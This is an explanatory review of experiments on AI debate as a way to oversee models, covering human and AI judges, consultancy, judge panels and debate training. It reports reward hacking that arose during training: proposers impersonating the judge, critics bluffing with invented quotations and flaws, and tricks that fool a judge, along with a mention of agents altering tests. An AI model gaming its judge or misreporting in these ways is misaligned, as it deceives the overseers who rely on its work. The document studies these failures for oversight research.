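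Combining the three debate groups gives a fairer picture. Of these 324 people, 48.5 per cent were right before the debate and 58.6 per cent afterwards. Fifty-eight moved to the right answer and 25 moved away from it, which would be very unlikely if debate had no effect. The combined group's starting accuracy is close to the consultancy group's, but the 10-point difference in final accuracy is still not significant (*p* ≈ 0.11). With only 80 people in consultancy, the comparison would often miss a true difference of less than about 17 points. The experiment gives good evidence that debate helped people with these questions, but only suggestive evidence that it helped more than consultancy.

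Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about as often as the 92 people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues think this shows that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the margin of error on the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, and 58.4 per cent is not significantly above chance.

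### Eight AI judges

The table shows how eight AI judges did on the same questions when nobody had told them what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
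| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

All but the smallest model ended up more accurate than the 92 people in the main debate group. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore refers to improvement through debate, not final accuracy. GPT-5.2 is an exception to the title's claim, because debate removed 37 per cent of its errors, compared with 28 per cent of the people's.

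Carro and colleagues also tested one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with consultancy. Its accuracy fell there too, from 84.38 to 76.56 per cent (*p* = .041). Its final scores in debate and consultancy did not differ significantly.

The more basic problem with the small models was that they were too easily swayed by the order of the speeches to benefit much from their content. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the debater with the true statement came first in the transcript, and 42.4 per cent when that debater came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent.

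To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false view of the general topic. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever view it had been given. With the false view, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent. Consultancy moved its accuracy towards 50 per cent with either view, as expected if the judge often defers to a consultant who is right half the time. Debate instead raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false view from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge both to keep its assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that doesn't change its answer may be following the first instruction.

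### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, a majority vote can correct some of them. After collecting their data, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8 per cent before and 65.3 per cent after. Both gains are significant (*p* = .028). After the debate, the two voting methods differ by only two groups.

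Simple arithmetic can account for the benefit of voting. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

For the 58.6 per cent accuracy that people averaged after a debate, this formula gives 62.8 per cent, almost exactly what the groups achieved. When individual accuracy is below 50 per cent, voting lowers it further, which helps explain why the groups started so low. A panel can only amplify whatever small benefit debate gives its members.

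Discussion in groups of people didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while confidence kept rising. People who discussed the question with two AI judges improved by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

For AI judges, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. Going from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven brought no reliable gain. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, though part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counted panels that never agreed (4.1 per cent) as wrong. Panels of seven drawn from several models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent through discussion. These mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference.

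In panels of identical models, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong (25.8 against 17.7 per cent with three judges). The difference was not significant after correction, and it reversed in mixed panels. If it were real, it would weaken the case for debate, which relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger comparison of debate and consultancy with human judges. The judges, 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, assessed whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the experts over three rounds, and judges could question them in both formats.

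Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. Across 448 consultancies, with the consultant assigned a side at random, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The final scores differ by 10 points (*p* < 0.01), of which only about 2 come from the debate judges' higher initial accuracy. Each person judged several claims, so the sessions provide less information than the same number of separate people would. Even so, this is much better evidence than Carro and colleagues' comparison.

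The advantage came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not significant. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates.

In the consultancies, a single expert often misled human judges who started out right. Judges kept a correct answer only 49.3 per cent of the time when the consultant argued against it, while 74.7 per cent of those who started with a wrong answer changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one. They were therefore somewhat better at resisting false arguments than true ones, but not by enough to make consultancy useful when the consultant was wrong half the time.

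In this study, GPT-4o scored 69.8 per cent after debate and Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7 per cent, almost the same as human judges. GPT-4o reached 78.5 per cent when it was given the persona of one of the human judges and the debaters knew that persona. All five kinds of judge, human and AI, did better with debate than with consultancy, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 19 points higher. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that debate helps people but not models.

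Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters relevant reference sources to cite, which Carro and colleagues' debaters lacked. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the judge evidence, as in the experiments on hidden stories.

### Knowing that the model is usually right

Both of these studies used assigned consultancy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead showed people the answer the model actually preferred and told them it was correct most of the time but not always. The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

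In their first experiment, 192 people could chat with a model before answering, and half first read one argument for each side. Those who did were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent, but the difference was not significant, and copying the model's answer would have scored 75 per cent. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, according to an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. Kenton and colleagues had found the same advantage with AI judges in open debate.

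In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half had a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the list and 74 per cent without it. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts thought that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

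A critic might do better than a list of questions, because it can present the contrary evidence instead of leaving the judge to find it. Neither experiment tested this over several turns, and the conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), says the null results reveal little about scalable oversight more broadly. It also says its authors knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a frontier model that chose its own answer. Carro and colleagues' results don't fill that gap. The researchers don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have picked the true statement, but GPT-4o picked it 86 per cent of the time before any debate. A person who copied GPT-4o would have far outscored the people who read the debates, but would not have been supervising the model.

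### How wide a gap debate can bridge

The weaker a judge is relative to the debaters, the more it can learn from them, but the harder it may find their arguments to assess. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to quantify this. It measures each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' answers. It then calculates separate judging and debating ratings from the results of debates between many pairings of models, and fits lines relating these ratings to general ability.

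The fitted lines can be used to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a given gap. The paper assumes that developers can bridge a wide gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If two steps each work 80 per cent of the time, both work 64 per cent of the time.

At a gap of 400 points, where people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 per cent of the time, the estimated success rate for debate is 51.7 per cent. This is almost no useful oversight, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The estimate approaches 50 per cent as the gap widens. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has the highest rate of the four oversight games in the paper. The others range from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent, but random play almost never wins those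 games.

The figure is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart. Each set of debates used just 20 questions. All the judges were AI models, so the curve can't predict how human judges would do.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is intermediate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, while the small models may be too weak to follow the arguments. GPT-5.2 could fall in between. Human judges don't fit this pattern well, because they benefited even though their gap was presumably the largest.

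Measuring judges' ability on a single scale may be the problem. The people in this study knew little about exoplanets or bioprinting, but most could probably follow a short argument about them. Gemma knew more of the answers beforehand but was much worse at weighing two sides. Debaters can supply missing knowledge in a few sentences, but not the ability to assess arguments.

### Why people and models might differ

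The simplest explanation for Carro and colleagues' result is prior knowledge. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the AI judges started with high scores and could learn little from a debate. People started near 50 per cent and had more to gain. Because of these different starting points, confusion could also raise accuracy in one group and lower it in the other. If a confusing debate made a quarter of judges answer at random, accuracy would rise from 41 to about 43 per cent in a group like the 92 people, and fall from 85 to about 76 per cent in a group like Claude Sonnet 4. Confusion can't explain why people ended up above 50 per cent, but it could explain much of the decline among models. Testing both kinds of judge on events too recent for the models to know about would help to separate the two effects.

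Deference explains the failures of consultancy better than it explains the difference between human and AI judges. Both kinds of judge often followed a lone expert who was wrong. In a debate, the judge has no single expert to follow and must choose some other way. Small models seem to have relied partly on which side came first. A debate judge can also end up deferring to one side if the critic is free to agree and the judge summarises the critic instead of checking its claims, as the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study did.

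Differences in attention may exaggerate the human advantage. Carro and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check or rushed, but they describe no similar filter for AI judges. Rahman and colleagues chose their 68 participants from 650 candidates and then removed poor-quality sessions. Both studies therefore measured fairly careful people, and the average paid rater, working quickly through many answers, might do worse.

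The choice of task may matter most. A person can connect a debater's mention of Concorde with something they already know, but few people could trace a program through a disputed input or check a proof in Lean. Carro and colleagues' questions need specialist facts and very little reasoning. Some are also less clear-cut than they should be, since no subject expert checked them. In one pair of statements, one says that the pandemic stopped astronomers from taking a new image of a black hole in 2020, and the other says that the pandemic and a perceived lack of progress led them to suspend the work. A judge could reasonably hesitate between them for reasons unrelated to debate.

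The human results also don't show which part of the debate helped. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues compared full debates with debates that stopped after the opening speeches, so the gains could have come entirely from hearing the other side once. Replies didn't help the human judges in the study by Parrish and colleagues, but those judges already had the key passages. Someone who knows nothing about a topic might learn more from a second speech.

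## Training models with debate

Most of the experiments so far ended once the judge gave a verdict. In debate training, the verdict becomes a reward, so a mistaken verdict also changes how the model answers later questions. Kenton and colleagues (2026) had a proposer solve a mathematics problem and a critic reply. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

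Training can make a model frequently exploit a weakness in the judge that it rarely exploited before. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers are right and 39 per cent are ordinary wrong answers. The other 1 per cent are wrong answers with a trick added, such as a note claiming that an expert has checked the result. The judge accepts 80 per cent of right answers, 30 per cent of ordinary wrong answers and 95 per cent of wrong answers with the trick. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by *e*^(*sr*), where *r* is its average reward and *s* is the amount of training, and then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent.

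| Amount of training (*s*) | Average reward | Right answers | Wrong answers with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 60% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 93% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 75% | 25% |
| 40 | 0.93 | 13% | 87% |

Training first removes ordinary mistakes, so accuracy rises. Then a trick that earns reward for wrong answers becomes more common, and accuracy collapses. The reward keeps rising throughout, so someone tracking only the reward would not notice the collapse.

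If a critic points out the trick, and the judge then accepts only 20 per cent of the answers that use it, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts before training rises from about 75.4 to just 76.1 per cent, because the trick is so rare. An inference-time study would therefore find almost no benefit. But training with the critic eliminates the trick along with the ordinary mistakes, and the proposer's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. A critic that is also being trained has a further advantage, since it encounters any new trick more often as the trick spreads and is rewarded for exposing it.

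In their blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts it. They expect AI judges to supply much of the reward in future, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to read quickly enough. People would set the rules of the debate and audit the results. The main worry is that gaming the judge could teach a model bad general habits. For example, a coding agent that earns reward by altering the tests might learn that the ends justify the means.

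They think training also matters for using debates to monitor deployed models, because debaters that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. They would first train the models to compete, starting before the models are inclined to collude, and later hold full debates as an occasional check.

### The first trained debaters

In 2023, Anthropic described an early attempt that used versions of Claude 2 and the hidden QuALITY stories. The models in previous tests had not engaged with their opponents' arguments, so each debater wrote a single speech without seeing the other's. A debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the opposing answer. This difference equals the logarithm of the odds the judge gave the debater's answer. If the judge gave one answer an 80 per cent chance, its debater received ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 and the opponent received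 −1.39.

Training made the debaters more persuasive, and choosing the best of several speeches made them more persuasive still. But the judge didn't become clearly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, which Anthropic's update attributed to the models of the time not being capable enough. Training the judge as well, using the right answers to 1,586 questions, raised its accuracy on 500 other questions from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, averaged over debaters of different strengths. A second judge, trained on the same questions without any speeches, stayed at about 67 per cent, so the first had learned something about reading debates.

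A year later, Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find such a link in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B that argued about the same kind of hidden story over two turns. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Without that training, it sided with a consultant 72 per cent of the time.

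At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the judge scored the debates that followed from each. Training then made the better version more likely, by an amount that depended on the judge's confidence. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer after each version, the target probability of preferring the first is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−7(*C*₁ − *C*₂)))

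With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, this comes to about 80 per cent.

The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5 per cent of debates. When two copies of it debated each other, the judge was 4 points more accurate than with two copies of the starting version (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also learned to win more often, but the judge's accuracy with them showed no upward trend. These are the average accuracies over all stages of training.

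| What the judge read | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| Debate | 77% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Two separate consultancies, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
| Single consultancy | 68% |

The judge was 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and 7 of those points came from seeing a case for each side. Rebuttals probably don't account for the other 2, because the judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which have no rebuttals, as after two-turn ones.

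The one-turn debates suggest that the way the models learned to argue is another cause. It was the only difference between these debates and double consultancies, whose transcripts have the same form. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any saved version of the consultant. The difference was significant for all but the last version of the consultant.

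A consultant can improve its score with any tactic that works on a judge who hears nobody else, even if the tactic works equally well for false answers. Arnesen and colleagues found signs of this. By the end of training, 98 per cent of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first, whereas the debater used 96 per cent more quoted words than at the start of training. Debaters' success with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Consultants therefore seem to have learned partly what appealed to one particular judge.

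In the one-turn version, debate training differed from consultancy training only in that the judge read an opposing speech before giving the reward. Competition was therefore enough, even without replies. But the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model give better answers, because the researchers assigned the answers.

### A critic against reward hacking

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They let the model choose its answers and measured how often those answers were right. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the validation problems, which were not used in training. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

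One model played both the proposer and the critic, with different instructions for each role. It could reason privately in both roles, and the judge saw only the finished text. In the debate runs, about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems and half trained it to criticise solutions. Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

The baseline was the same training without a critic. To estimate an upper limit, the team also trained the model using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which bases rewards on the true answers.

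| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the answer only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The share of the gap that the critic recovered is its gain over the baseline divided by the largest gain available:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is much less certain than it looks. It is based on three baseline runs and four debate runs, but only one run with true answers. If that run's peak had been a point higher, the recovered share would be 37 per cent, and if a point lower, 57 per cent. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

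Accuracy after the peak matters more to a developer than the two points. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as in the invented example. The model trained with a critic took longer to reach its peak but then stayed near it. On tasks where nobody knows the true answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training the baseline at its best point.

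The judge's reliability followed a similar course. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth. If *a* right answers are accepted and *b* rejected, and *c* wrong answers are accepted and *d* rejected, the coefficient is

(*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

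The coefficient is 0.35 for the earlier judge who accepted 63 of 70 right answers and 18 of 30 wrong ones. It falls whether a judge becomes too lenient or too harsh. The coefficient declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

The baseline model learned crude tricks, inserting commentary in which it impersonated the judge or the critic. This commentary appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the impersonation didn't develop and the judge kept checking solutions step by step, although the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

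A simple filter could probably catch a solution that impersonates the judge, and a baseline with such a filter would be a harder test for debate. Kenton and colleagues tried two other simple remedies, and both did worse than the plain baseline. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. In the one-turn debates about stories, by contrast, the benefit came from reading two speeches together. The difference may be explained by the fact that those speeches always defended opposite answers, one of them right, whereas two attempts at a mathematics problem can both be wrong.

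Elasky and colleagues found that, at inference time, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. By this standard, a model that starts slightly worse than its judge at solving problems doesn't look like a promising critic, although solving and checking are different skills. A test before training might have missed most of the benefit that Kenton and colleagues found, because it appeared only as the baseline's judge got worse.

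They also tested whether the reward could override bad instructions by telling the proposer to give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, and sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. By the end of training, it ignored the instruction and solved problems about as well as a normally instructed model, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues note that this is a mild test, because a model can learn to ignore an instruction more easily than it can unlearn a behavior from earlier training.

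### When a rebuttal helps

In preliminary tests with the normal judge, letting the proposer answer the critique brought no further benefit. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could no longer solve most problems on its own and had to rely more on the debaters.

With the weakened judge, a critique followed by a rebuttal gave the most stable verdicts and the most accurate proposer. A critique alone came second, and the bare answer came last. Adding the rebuttal raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. The weakened judge started out less reliable than the normal judge, but its reliability declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting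 level.

The transcripts are less encouraging. Without a rebuttal, critics mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them. With a rebuttal, critics still bluffed, and proposers responded with capital letters and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the proposers gave better first answers, which are the only part of the debate that a deployed model would keep.

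The rebuttal may have helped by letting the proposer expose false objections that the judge couldn't check. Such objections were rare in the inference-time experiments where rebuttals made little difference. In their post about those experiments, Elasky and colleagues cautioned that their result didn't rule out a benefit from rebuttals in training. The new evidence supports that caution, but only for a judge that the researchers deliberately handicapped.

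### Paying the critic to win

In this form of debate, the critic receives a reward of 1 whenever the judge rejects the answer, even if the answer is right. Suppose the judge accepts a right answer 90 per cent of the time when the critic agrees with it, and 45 per cent of the time when the critic invents a flaw. The critic's average reward is then 0.10 for agreeing and 0.55 for inventing a flaw. Training will therefore favour inventing flaws, even if the critic is instructed to be honest.

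Kenton and colleagues observed this directly. By default, they prompted the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but they also tried prompting it to attack. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and both prompts led to the same behaviour. Critics pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but they also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

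The harm was greater in another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. It trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to debate competition mathematics before a weaker judge. In one run, the model's accuracy as a proposer ended between that of a model trained with consultancy and that of a model trained on the true answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct answers, because the critic had learned to argue against solutions whether or not they were wrong. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the training methods gave similar accuracy.

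A single run isn't enough to establish how much the critic helped. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and think this is why the other team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left the model more to learn.

The proposer can improve even while the judge's verdicts become less accurate. A judge who believes too many false objections can still reward right answers more often than wrong ones, as did the harsh judge described earlier, who was right only 43 per cent of the time.

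This only works up to a point. If the judge accepts just 2 per cent of right answers, the average difference can't exceed 0.02, which leaves the proposer with almost nothing to learn from. Something like this probably happened in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit. Critiques became much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic starts with an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

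Word limits restored the balance. They applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. The critic lost reward in proportion to how far its critique exceeded the limit. With a 150-word limit, critics became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer remained accurate.

The limits also constrain an honest critic. A hundred words are enough to quote and correct an arithmetic slip, but may be too few to explain why a plausible step in a long proof fails. A proposer could then learn to make the mistakes that take longest to explain. Kenton and colleagues regard the limits as a stopgap and say that without some restriction on the debaters, debate training is likely to produce a critic that hacks the judge.

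Another option is to change the critic's reward. In preliminary experiments, allowing draws did no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the true answers, while keeping the proposer frozen. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Its difficulty was evidently in persuading the judge, perhaps because the judge's votes were too erratic or too hard to change.

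Rewards of this kind require known correct answers, which a developer won't have for the tasks that matter most. In programming, an automatic check could replace those answers by rewarding the critic only if the input it names makes the program fail, but no such check exists for most objections to a research plan.

### Training the prover and the estimator

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments, changes both the critic's job and its reward. The proposer, called the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play both roles on QuALITY questions.

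At the end of each debate, GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final subclaim several times, and the majority answer became the verdict. The estimator trained after every round of debates to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and these verdicts. The prover trained only every fifth round, which fits the theorists' advice to train the critic more often than the proposer.

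Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, of 1 billion parameters, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 per cent with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a printed example, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent even though it could read the story.

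Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that small models alone don't explain it. Their results don't support such a firm conclusion. A prover that hardly changes hasn't responded to its incentives, so the experiment shows little about what behavior those incentives would produce. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou list model size, limited computing power and unreliable verdicts on the final subclaims among the study's limitations. Training the 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days.

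The failure shows that the prover must first be able to break a claim into relevant parts, a skill the theory assumes. Guan and Hou propose measuring and improving this skill before any reinforcement learning, then training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, and then having the prover and estimator compete.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Kenton and colleagues gave up about half of each batch to train a critic, and cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two roles stable. They consider training the critic essential because frozen critics were no better than no critic in preliminary experiments. But Arcadia Alignment, which used best-of-N selection instead of training, found that an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one.

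| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How the proposer improves | Training changes its weights | Selection among 50 stored answers to each question |
| Fixed critic | Frozen models used through an API | Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model as the proposer |
| Critiques behind each score | One | An average over 50 |
| Tasks | Mathematics problems | Programs, grid puzzles and Lean proofs |
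| Result with the fixed critic | Similar to or worse than no critic | Similar to an optimised critic |

The first row may be the most important. A frozen critic and a frozen judge act as a single frozen grader, which is better than the judge alone but still has blind spots. A proposer in training can learn to exploit those blind spots on every question, which best-of-N selection can't do.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that this difference is large. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, reward hacking began sooner in the baseline. The judge-based reward also generalized to new problems better than the reward from true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A proposer could therefore learn a general way to fool the judge from relatively few examples.

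The critics' instructions are a more mundane possible explanation. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede. Kenton and colleagues' default prompt encouraged critics to agree with correct solutions, and their critics often conceded until they were trained. If the frozen critics had similar instructions, they may have kept conceding to wrong answers, and a stricter prompt might have achieved much of what training did.

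Averaging over 50 critiques probably explains less, because reinforcement learning also averages over many debates. Using one critique per answer should therefore slow the proposer's learning more than misdirect it.

Neither result is conclusive, because the frozen-critic experiments were preliminary and the best-of-N experiments had the limits described earlier. Both findings could be correct if a fixed critic is good enough early in training but inadequate later.

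The critic may not need to learn throughout training either. Kenton and colleagues had proposers and critics from nearby stages of training play against each other. The critic appeared to stop improving after about a quarter of the training steps, and the proposer after about 40 per cent. A direct test would train three proposers with the same judge: one against a prompted critic that may not concede, one against a critic frozen a quarter of the way through training, and one against a critic that keeps learning. If the second proposer did as well as the third, developers could give most of the critic's share of training to the proposer instead.
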